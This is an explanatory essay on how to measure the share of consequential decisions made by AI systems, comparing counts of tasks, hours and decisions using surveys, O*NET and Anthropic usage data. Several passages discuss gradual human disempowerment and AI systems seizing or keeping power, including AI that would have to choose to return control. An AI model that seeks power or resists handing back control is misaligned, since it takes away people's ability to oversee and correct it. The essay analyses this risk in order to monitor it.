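# Choosing a unit for tracking how much consequential decision-making has passed to AI systems

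## What is being tracked, and what a unit has to do

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, contrasting it with the more familiar story in which a powerful AI system escapes control and seizes power. In their account, people and organisations hand over work and choices piece by piece, mostly for sensible reasons, and together these handovers may leave people with little say over how their societies run.

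To track how much consequential decision-making has passed to AI systems, a monitor has to choose a unit to count. The unit could be a task, an hour of work, a sum of wages, a decision, or an amount of money or other resources that somebody controls. The choice matters because the same organisation can look almost wholly automated in one unit and barely automated in another.

### The argument in steps

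The argument starts from the observation that large social systems serve human interests tolerably well. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours grants in *Gradual disempowerment* that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points out that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer under them.

Kulveit and colleagues trace this rough fit to two sources. One is the control people exert openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that economies, states and cultures cannot run without people. A state that is funded by taxes on wages, and needs clerks and soldiers, has a reason to keep its population healthy, schooled and reasonably content, whatever its rulers would prefer. Firms similarly depend on workers turning up.

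AI systems then become able to do the same work better or for less. For example, a financial firm installs a trading system that beats human traders, or a politician wins an election with AI advisers. 80,000 Hours stresses that these first adopters experience success, not disempowerment. Their competitors then copy them. Once AI systems do enough of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them.

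The open controls weaken too. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI strategy was better. That board still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but it has lost much of its effective authority, its actual influence on the outcome. Such losses can spread between domains, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.

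Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become effectively irreversible. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, gives three reasons in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take it back themselves. And removing AI from every process that relies on it would be costly and complex.

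It is unclear how likely any of this is, and 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain. Tom Davidson is more sceptical in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if developers succeed in making AI systems pursue the goals they intend, all humans could still lose power, but Davidson guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. On this view, owners of capital keep their power.

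Another objection, from sociology, is that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). People have rarely met a major technology so passively. This seems a fair criticism of the argument as a forecast, but it weakens the case for monitoring less, because people have to see something before they can oppose it.

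### Proposed measures and a general formula

Kulveit and colleagues proposed several economic measures that would make the process visible. Three of them bear directly on the choice of unit:

- the AI share of GDP, GDP being the total value of what a country produces;
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make;
- the scale of AI spending that no human supervises.

A single firm can score high on one measure of AI decision-making and low on another. For example, a haulage company's AI system might plan every route while its directors approve every contract and payment. The AI would then do much of the work that brings in revenue, but it would make no major decisions and spend nothing unsupervised.

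Each measure also depends on judgements that its short description leaves out. Counting "major" decisions requires ranking decisions by importance. Applying words like "mainly" and "unsupervised" requires a rule that separates an AI decision from a human decision made with AI help. The GDP measure also needs such a rule, because national accounts break output down by industry, not by whether a person or a program did the work.

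One formula covers all of these cases and puts the judgements where a reader can inspect them:

AI share = sum(w × a) / sum(w)

Here w is an item's weight in the total, and a is the degree to which AI did or decided the item, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). An attribution rule sets a. The choice of unit largely determines w. In a plain count of tasks, every item has a weight of 1, in a count of hours the weight is the time the work took, and in a count of decisions it might be the money at stake.

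Suppose an office makes three decisions in a week. AI makes two small ones, with a weight of 1 each, and a person makes one large one, with a weight of 8. A simple count treats all three alike, so the AI share is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%. With the weights included, it is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 8 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 8), which is 2/10, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but 67% measures how often AI decides, while 20% measures how much of what is at stake it decides.

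Now suppose the person chose from a shortlist that an AI system had drawn up, and the attribution rule gives AI half the credit for the large decision. The share by count rises from 67% to 83%, and the share by weight rises from 20% to 60%. A single disputable judgement about one decision has tripled the weighted share. Weighting makes the result depend on a few heavily weighted decisions, and those may well be the ones where it is hardest to establish who decided.

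Decisions still need to be weighted by importance, because the concern is with consequential ones, meaning those that seriously affect people's lives, large sums of money, or the rules for later decisions. An office that lets AI sort its post but has people decide its budget has passed little consequential decision-making to AI.

### Five tests for a unit

Most things we could count would make poor warnings. Five tests help to choose among them: whether the unit tracks influence, how early it changes, how often it raises a false alarm, whether data exist, and how easily people can game it.

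#### Does it track influence?

AI systems' share of decision-making can change gradually while their influence changes suddenly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, the size of the smallest ones, and whether humans or AI systems belong to them.

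A committee of five that decides by majority shows why this matters. If AI systems hold two seats, they need at least one human vote to win, and the three humans can still win by themselves. If AI systems hold three seats, they can decide everything without a human vote, and the humans can no longer win without AI support. The rise in the AI share of seats from 40% to 60% doesn't by itself show that the humans have lost control of the committee. Even a count of coalitions would miss some of the influence that Moon and Boudreaux have in mind, such as agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who choose.

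#### How early does it move?

Lead time is the time between an indicator's signal and the point when a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse. Davidson argues that a gradual problem is less urgent than a sudden one because people will understand it better once it starts and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline so subtly that nobody detects it before human authority is gone.

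Both positions depend on whether a usable signal arrives in time. Davidson's advice to wait is sound only if something visible changes while people can still act on it. The sequence that 80,000 Hours describes suggests that the obvious indicators are inadequate, because in the early stages profits are up and adopters are pleased. Measures of visible harm would probably change late. Boudreaux would watch trends in the decision process itself, including how much time people have to decide and how wide a range of matters an AI system handles. Moon and Boudreaux's model also has a formal end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A monitor could in principle estimate how far away that state is.

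#### How often does it raise a false alarm?

We would usually estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate by counting how often it crossed its threshold and nothing followed. No society has yet lost its influence to AI systems, so there are no past cases to count. The nearest substitute is to check whether staff in departments where the AI share has risen sharply can still do the work and reverse the arrangement. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this capacity to restore human decision-making. If most departments with a high share could take the work back next month, the share is a poor warning sign.

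Jedlička's criticism applies here too. Trends can stall or reverse once people react to them, so a rising AI share is evidence about the present but a weak basis for extrapolation. A lower threshold also gives an earlier signal but unavoidably produces more false ones.

#### Do data exist?

The quantities closest to influence are mostly not measured. Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. *I started with a workplace question*, a 2026 essay on dependence on AI, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence humans retain, which fairly describes what is missing.

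The public website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers metrics of AI's role in important social functions. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate measure of AI-driven power, built from indicators that policymakers could follow over time. But an aggregate measure is only as good as its indicators. Official statistics on jobs, hours and pay go back decades, whereas few organisations keep any record of who or what made a given decision. A monitor's builders will therefore be tempted to use units that are easy to obtain but only loosely connected to influence.

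#### How easily can people game it?

Managers of the office with three decisions could lower its reported AI share of 67% without changing who decides what. If they split the one large human decision into eight small ones and sign each separately, AI makes two decisions out of ten, and its share by count falls to 20%. Weighting prevents this, since eight pieces with a weight of 1 still add up to 8. But managers can still lower a weighted share by arguing that whatever AI decides is of low importance.

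Distortion can also happen without intent to deceive. Jedlička draws on the idea of performativity from the sociology of economics, which holds that indices and models can help bring about the reality they supposedly measure. Bank runs are a similar case, in which the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. Publishing a high AI share might alarm a legislature into protecting human roles, or it might persuade the remaining firms that everyone else has automated and that they should hurry to do the same.

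### Objection: adoption can empower people

Most figures on AI measure use, and use may be good for the user. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers. If everyone has AI write all their code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be glad that AI is doing so much valuable work. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build.

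Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Davidson goes further, arguing that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

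The objection is right about adoption figures alone, but they still show where to look, because people cannot lose influence through replacement where no replacement has happened. A second measurement then has to establish whether people have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviews with users, checks on whether people can still predict what a system will do, and test cases that reveal rubber-stamping.

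Research of this second kind, into what AI use does to people, is feasible on a large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for patterns of disempowerment. It found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to carry out word for word, and users treating the AI as an authority figure. In user feedback data, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain. The study concerns individuals and their assistants, so it offers little direct evidence about boards or ministries.

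Self-reports deserve some caution. Boudreaux feels empowered but also worries about a tendency to accept whatever the model offers, and sometimes treats a recommendation's convenience as a warning sign. On Davidson's point, a monitor does not have to settle whether a given handover was wise. Someone who has delegated to an excellent system for good reasons would still want to know whether the delegation can be undone.

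### Objection: a smaller share need not leave people worse off

The AI share is a relative measure, and a group's share can fall while its members do well. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett described a scenario in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but enjoy a high absolute standard of living. He objected that the argument's use of "disempowerment" did not distinguish such a world from much worse ones.

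*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) draws the distinction the objection depends on, between power-over and power-to. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, including building a good life. Holding illegitimate power over someone disempowers them, but one party can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may gain a great deal of power-to from the resulting wealth, and the patients gain some as well.

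The formula cannot show this difference, because the AI share and the human share always add up to 100%. In the earlier example of three decisions, the person starts fully in charge of the large one, and the AI share by weight is 20%. If AI then takes on ten small decisions that nobody made before, the AI total rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%. The share also reached 60% when AI took over half of the large decision, but in that case the human total, sum(w × (1 − a)), fell from 8 to 4. Here it stays at 8. A monitor that publishes the human total next to the AI share can therefore tell growth from displacement.

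That fixes the arithmetic but does not show that relative decline is harmless, and Bales gives two reasons why it may not be. The first is scarcity, since AI systems that acquire land, natural resources or factories may leave less for people, even if nobody steals anything. The second is what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This could happen even while people live comfortably from day to day. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment likewise can be met even if people survive and prosper materially.

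Bales was writing about AI systems that actively seek power, and concluded that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, for which the case is speculative. The point about scarcity applies more easily to gradual disempowerment, and it affects the choice of unit. A falling human share is weak evidence of loss when the total can grow, as with the world's output of software, and much stronger evidence when the total is fixed, as with land or the votes on a board.

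## Counting tasks

Most published figures on how much work AI does come from counting tasks. Labour economists already had a standard list of tasks, and researchers can match both survey answers and AI companies' usage records to it.

### How O*NET divides a job

The list comes from the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) note in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* that the Pew Research Center and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both built their studies of AI at work on O*NET's hierarchy of activities.

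*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes O*NET's task hierarchy. Each occupation has its own task statements, each scored for how essential it is to doing the job well. O*NET links these statements to 2,040 "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share. It groups those into 332 intermediate activities, then into 37 broader ones, and then into 9. Researchers tend to call entries at any of these levels "tasks".

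The entries vary a lot in size. One of the main entries for an economics professor is "Research topics in area of expertise", which covers brainstorming, building models, cleaning data and writing to co-authors.

### From a task list to an AI share

The general formula, sum(w × a) / sum(w), needs four steps here:

1. List the tasks that each occupation involves.
2. Count the workers who do each task. Every pair of a worker and a task is one item, with a weight w of 1.
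3. Choose an attribution rule and use it to set a, between 0 and 1, for every pair.
4. Add up the values of a and divide by the number of pairs.

The third step causes most of the confusion because its three common rules measure different things. For example, an insurance office might have ten clerks who all do the same five tasks, which makes 50 clerk-task pairs. AI could do four of the five tasks. The clerks use AI in 20 of the 50 pairs, and in 5 of those 20 they hand over the whole task and only take back the result.

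- **Exposure** is the share of tasks that AI could do: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- **Adoption** is the share for which workers use it: 20 / 50, or 40%.
- **Automation** is the share that workers hand over whole: 5 / 50, or 10%.

Any of these could appear in a headline as the share of the office's work that AI does. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) uses a mixed measure. It counts a task as covered if a language model could in theory do it and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to augmentative use, where AI helps a person do the task, then averages the tasks by the time workers spend on them. If the clerks' tasks all take equally long, these weights give (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.5) / 50, or 25%. The half weight is a convention. A clerk who asks AI to check a calculation has handed over much less than half of the task, and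 one who accepts a draft assessment with a few edits may have handed over more.

### Exposure: what AI could do

Exposure scores are predictions. Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known set in 2024. They marked a task as exposed if they thought a language model with GPT-4's abilities could at least double a worker's productivity on it. They made several versions of the scores, which assume progressively greater capabilities.

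Bick and colleagues compared these scores with workers' reported AI use. Across tasks, the scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in adoption, depending on the version. Some predictions were far off. The scores predict that 54% of receptionists use generative AI at work, but 8% do. For chief executives, they predict 52%, but the actual figure is 80%. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, confidential data and weak incentives hold clerical workers back, while people with a lot of autonomy in their jobs face fewer barriers. If so, exposure scores understate AI use among some of the people who make the most consequential decisions.

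The scores also go out of date. Yin and colleagues got notably different results when they repeated the method with newer models in 2026. A monitor based on exposure would therefore register a change whenever a better model came out, even if nobody had changed how they work. Exposure is an early signal, but it produces many false alarms.

### Adoption: what workers use AI for

To measure adoption, Bick and colleagues used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 respondents per round. The full list of 2,040 activities was too long to show respondents, so they gave their occupation and then saw the ten most important activities for that occupation. They ticked those they perform in their job, 4.7 on average. Users of generative AI then ticked the tasks that it regularly helps them with. The results pool four rounds between August 2025 and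 May 2026.

In the last of these rounds, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. About two in five tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% exceed 50%. The highest rate, 61%, is for reading documents to gather technical information, with preparing research reports just behind. No respondent reported using AI to drive trucks to work sites or collect biological specimens from patients.

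Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Bick and colleagues also estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in a worker's AI use on other tasks increases use on a given task by 5 to 7 points. This is consistent with people learning to use AI for one task and then applying it to others, though some of the effect could still come from keener people ending up in certain kinds of work. If people do learn this way, adoption could keep rising for some time even without better models.

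The survey probably misses some use, because people may not notice AI built into other software. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. The questions also define generative AI as something that responds to prompts, so respondents would probably not report a scoring system that turns down loan applications unprompted.

The adoption rate also covers only workers who still do the task, which is a more serious problem for tracking disempowerment. Suppose the insurance office starts sending some files straight to an AI system, which eliminates the five pairs in which clerks handed over the whole task. Adoption among the clerks falls from 20 / 50, or 40%, to 15 / 45, or 33%, even though AI now does more without them. To avoid this, a monitor would have to start from a fixed list of the tasks the organisation gets done, and keep each task on the list after the last employee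 stops doing it.

### Why chat logs give a different answer

AI companies' chat logs record what people type, while surveys rely on workers' memory, and the two differ widely on what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, using the share of AI use that goes to each of the 332 intermediate activities. The correlation between the survey and the chat logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between the companies' own data were little higher, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

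The table shows the most common task in each source, with O*NET's titles shortened. The first four columns of figures give each task's share of AI use, and the last gives the share of US workers whose occupation includes that task in O*NET.

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing texts | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
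| Designing software and computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Looking up information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Editing accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT use but appears in the O*NET task lists of only 2.4% of workers. That figure is far below the share of workers who edit, because for most occupations O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as drafting legal documents or preparing a report.

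A classifier is a program, usually itself a language model, that assigns each chat to an O*NET task. It makes mistakes because a task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular occupation, whereas the chat usually shows only the activity. If an economics professor asks for help with some data, the right entry would be "Research topics in area of expertise". Without information about the user's job, the classifier may well assign the chat to an entry about analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Entries with generic titles therefore collect chats from every kind of job.

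Better classifiers would not remove the whole difference, because OpenAI counts single messages, Anthropic counts whole conversations, and the two companies have different customers. The number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, how many people use AI for it, and how many chats it takes each time. If two tasks are equally common and have equal adoption, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one, a count of messages makes the first look ten times as important.

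The disagreement is less widespread than the correlations suggest. A single task accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each of the chat logs, and the sources agree more on the ranking of tasks than on their shares. But they do differ on directing an organisation's operations, the task in the table closest to consequential decision-making. About a third of the workers who do this task use AI for it, yet it is almost absent from the chat logs, so someone who had only those logs would conclude that AI is barely used in management.

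Anthropic found a similar gap in its June 2026 report on Claude use. Managers made up 23% of the users it surveyed, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than management. That may be so, but a manager's request for help with a reorganisation plan could also easily be classified as writing or analysis.

### Automation and autonomy in the Anthropic Economic Index

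That report belongs to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series that tracks what people use Claude for and how much work they hand over to it. For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude then matched the anonymised transcripts to O*NET tasks and to five types of interaction.

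Anthropic counts two of the types as automation. In "directive" use, the user sets a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over the task but gives comments as needed. The other three types count as augmentation: working through a task with Claude, asking for explanations, and asking for feedback on one's own work.

On Claude.ai, automation rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, when it overtook augmentation. By November, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation was at 52%. In the API, about three quarters of exchanges were automated. The next edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), used data from February 2026 and found that augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the API.

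These are shares of what people do with Claude. They leave out work that nobody brings to Claude, so 45% automation on Claude.ai does not mean that AI does 45% of any kind of work in the wider economy. The unit is also unstable, because the number of tasks can rise with no change in what the software produces. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now accounts for a large part of the API traffic, and it splits a piece of work into many small calls that each get their own task label.

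The distinction between automation and augmentation does seem to capture a real difference. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where AI use mainly automates work and grew where use is most augmentative. However, their measure of use comes from Claude conversations matched to O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues argue that this matching assigns AI use to the wrong occupations, because generic task entries pick up chats from people in other jobs.

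A task can be highly automated and still leave the AI little to decide. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. The index therefore has a separate score for autonomy, or how much decision-making the user delegates, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic estimates that the average on Claude.ai in November 2025 was 3.4.

In the June edition, this score averages 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product for longer pieces of work. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat and Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. More capable models account for only part of the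 gap, which is still 0.26 points among sessions that use Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model.

This is the closest that task data come to measuring a transfer of decisions, and it shows that the transfer can grow while the list of tasks stays the same. But the score relies on Claude rating its own conversations, and Anthropic checked those ratings against a human researcher's on only a small set of transcripts, enough to call them directionally accurate. The scale also ignores stakes. Someone who lets Claude design a whole game has delegated many choices, but very few of them matter to anyone else.

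The June edition was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's dashboard for the index listed 26 June as its last update. A monitor that depends on the index has to accept Anthropic's timetable and changes of method. The June edition introduced new sampling and new categories, and it reports no overall automation percentage to compare with the 45% from November 2025.

### What a task list leaves out

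A plain count of tasks records drafting a letter and approving a merger as one task each. Even a single entry can cover very different amounts of work. Anthropic points out that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase.

The task list may not include choosing which tasks to do. Suppose an AI system at the insurance office sorts the incoming claims and decides which ones a clerk will examine closely. The clerks still do the same five tasks, so the AI share doesn't change, even though the system now has agenda control. O*NET has entries for directing operations, but it attaches them to particular occupations, and the office may have nobody in those jobs.

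A fixed list also misses work that AI creates. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe employees turning to "meta-work", which means building tools to see what their AI agents are doing and monitoring the agents' pipelines. If human control survives in heavily automated organisations, much of it will probably consist of work like this. A task list that predates the agents would leave this work out and so understate what people still do.

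### Do importance weights repair this?

The obvious remedy is to replace the equal weights with O*NET's importance scores. These help within an occupation, where they separate a job's main tasks from its minor ones. For example, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, according to *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026), but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important for results. Weighting by importance would lower the AI share of research compared with a plain count of sessions.

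The importance scores don't help in comparing tasks across occupations, because each score measures a task's importance only within its own job. Suppose a company has 99 secretaries, whose one task is drafting letters, and a chief executive, whose one task is approving mergers. AI drafts all the letters and has no part in the mergers. Without weights, the AI share is 99%. Each task is essential to its own job, so both could receive the top importance score, and the share would still be 99%. If approving mergers had 1,000 times the weight of drafting letters, the share would be 99 / 1,099, or 9%. That weight has to come from outside the task list, for example from the money at stake.

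Anthropic has tried different weights in a measure it calls effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. The measure is based on how long each task takes, how often it comes up and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers score high although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two fills most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than a simple count would suggest, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the hands-on laboratory work that takes the most time. These weights clearly improve the measure for jobs but may make it worse for decisions, since a consequential decision, such as signing a merger, can take only a few seconds.

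Task data are more useful for tracking a short list of tasks that involve judgement about other people or large sums than for producing a single total. The survey already provides adoption rates for several of these tasks: 50% for evaluating whether a project is feasible, 40% for resolving personnel or operational problems, and 5% for prescribing medical treatments or devices. A sharp rise in the rate for prescribing would be worth investigating even if the average for all tasks had not changed. However, the rates don't show whether the person or the AI made the decision. One manager may have AI polish a letter of dismissal while another has it choose whom to dismiss, and both would count as using AI to resolve a personnel problem.

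## Counting hours

Counting hours gives long tasks more weight than short ones. But once AI does some of the work, it is unclear whose time to count, and four different quantities all pass as "AI hours":

- **Human hours assisted**: the time people spend working with AI.
- **Human hours saved**: the extra time people would have needed to do the same work without AI.
- **Machine running time**: the time AI systems spend working.
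- **Human-equivalent hours**: the time a skilled person would have needed for the work the AI systems did.

Suppose ten office staff each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in total. They also have an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step work without constant prompting. In one week the agent completes 100 jobs, spending half an hour on each. A skilled person would have taken 8 hours per job. The staff spend 40 of their 400 hours instructing the agent and checking its results.

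| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours assisted | 40 / 400 | 10% |
| Human hours saved | (800 − 40) / 400 | 190% |
| Machine running time | 50 / (400 + 50) | 11% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 800 / (400 + 800) | 67% |

Without the agent, the staff would need to work 760 more hours, which is the 800 hours the jobs would take them minus the 40 they now spend on the agent. The result exceeds 100% because it is the ratio of those extra hours to the hours people actually worked, not a share of a total.

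### What workers report

The best public data on the first two measures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which also supplied the adoption rates for tasks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the hours series every quarter.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, build the first measure from two questions. Employed people who used generative AI for their job in the past week say whether they used it on one, several or all of their workdays. They also say how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The answers give a lower and an upper bound, and the series reports the midpoint. Anyone who didn't use AI counts as zero.

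The survey's brackets are wide. Someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI for one to four hours every day has between 5 and 20 assisted hours. The midpoint is 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week, but the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 50%. In an early paper on the survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming gave only a range, estimating that between 1% and 5% of all US work hours were AI-assisted in late 2024.

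In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the same economists ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without AI. The answer options range from less than one hour to more than four.

Hours assisted rose from 4.1% of all work hours around the end of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Hours saved rose from 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.6% in the next quarter and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The latest figures work out to about 21 minutes saved per assisted hour, much the same as at the start. So the growth in hours saved seems to come from people using AI for longer.

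Figures for single occupations are higher in some cases but vary more from quarter to quarter. In computer and mathematical jobs, the share of assisted hours was 11.9% in the second quarter of 2025, 9.7% at the end of that year and 15.1% two quarters later. The dip is unlikely to reflect a real fall in AI use. Dror Poleg, who charts the savings by industry, averages three quarters because splitting the survey makes single quarters vary from sampling alone. A monitor should use the same averaging before treating a jump in one sector as a real change.

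### How far to trust the reports

The St. Louis Fed calls self-reported savings "inherently approximate". Respondents have to imagine the same week without AI, and they may well forget the time they spent rewriting prompts or correcting output. The brackets also start at "less than 1 additional hour", so respondents can't report that AI slowed them down. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that time spent on some tasks had increased by as much as 346% with AI tools, while hours of deep focus had fallen by 2%.

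A second survey allows a rough check. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* covers a March 2026 survey that asked recent users almost the same question:

| Time saved in the past week | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI took additional time | 3% |

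In the same survey, 55% of workers said they had used AI for their job, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. That makes about 39% of all workers, which matches the 39.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey for the second quarter.

The time savings can also be compared, with some guesswork. If each user in the Census survey saved the midpoint of their bracket, and those in the top bracket saved five hours, the average user saved about 1.9 hours. Spread over all workers, that is 1.8% of a 40-hour week. If those in the top bracket saved eight hours, the figure is 2.2%, the same as in the Real-Time Population Survey.

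The two surveys don't match exactly on the share of users who saved the most time. The think tank ITIF (2025) reported that 20.5% of recent users in the November 2024 round of the Real-Time Population Survey had saved four hours or more, compared with 15% who had saved more than four hours in the later Census survey. One likely reason is that the Census Bureau defines AI more broadly, giving machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so its users include people who hardly notice the AI they use.

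The two surveys agree, so the result is unlikely to be a sampling accident. But both rely on the same kind of guess, so their agreement can't show that people judge their time savings correctly. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, as long as people's errors stay about the same from one quarter to the next.

These surveys also measure agents' work poorly. In the office example, each of the ten staff saves 76 hours a week and would tick "more than 4 hours", the same box as someone who saves five. The question about assisted hours covers only active use, so it misses whatever an agent does while its user is busy with something else. The surveys suit people who work with a chatbot, but they will miss more as work moves to agents.

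### Running time and human-equivalent hours

Computers log running time automatically, so the data are precise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026, after an elevenfold increase. If each researcher works one eight-hour day, agents account for 5.7 / 6.7, or 85%, of all working time.

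But running time is a poor measure of how much work AI does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. If the office's agent became twice as fast, it would run for 25 hours instead of 50, and its share would fall from 11% to 6% with no change in what it produces. Hours spent on a failed approach would raise its share.

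Human-equivalent hours avoid this by measuring the work done, but calculating them requires two more facts. The first is how many jobs the agent finished properly. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of delegated research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and 46% of those that would take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. If the office's agent got 35 of its 100 jobs right, it would have done 280 human-equivalent hours of work, and its share would be 280 / 680, or 41% instead of 67%.

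The second is how long a person would have taken, which is hard to know even under controlled conditions. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of timed attempts at its test tasks fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If the office's figure of 8 hours is such an estimate, the true length could easily be 2 hours or 32, which would make the AI share 33% or 89%. Errors partly cancel out over many different jobs, but not when one estimate covers a hundred jobs of the same kind.

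#### Work nobody would have paid for

Even with perfect estimates, human-equivalent hours can rise sharply while people work exactly as before. Suppose the agent's 100 jobs are background reports on small suppliers. Without the agent, each report would take staff 8 hours, so the office would have them write only five a week, on the largest suppliers. It orders 100 because the agent makes them almost free.

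Only five reports, or 40 hours, replace work that people would have done. If we count only those hours, the AI share is 40 / 440, or 9%. If the office ordered 1,000 reports, the share by human-equivalent hours would rise to 8,000 / 8,400, or 95%, even though the staff would still work 400 hours.

Counting only the jobs the organisation would otherwise have given to people works for measuring replacement, but it could hide a real shift in influence. If managers start dropping suppliers because of the agent's new reports, the agent affects decisions that nobody used to make on such evidence. A monitor therefore needs both this count and the total for all jobs, with the extra work shown separately.

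Anthropic has published a figure that combines hours with a stricter attribution rule. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude, but its rule credits whoever carried the work forward, which comes closer to measuring influence than running time does.

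### METR's time horizon

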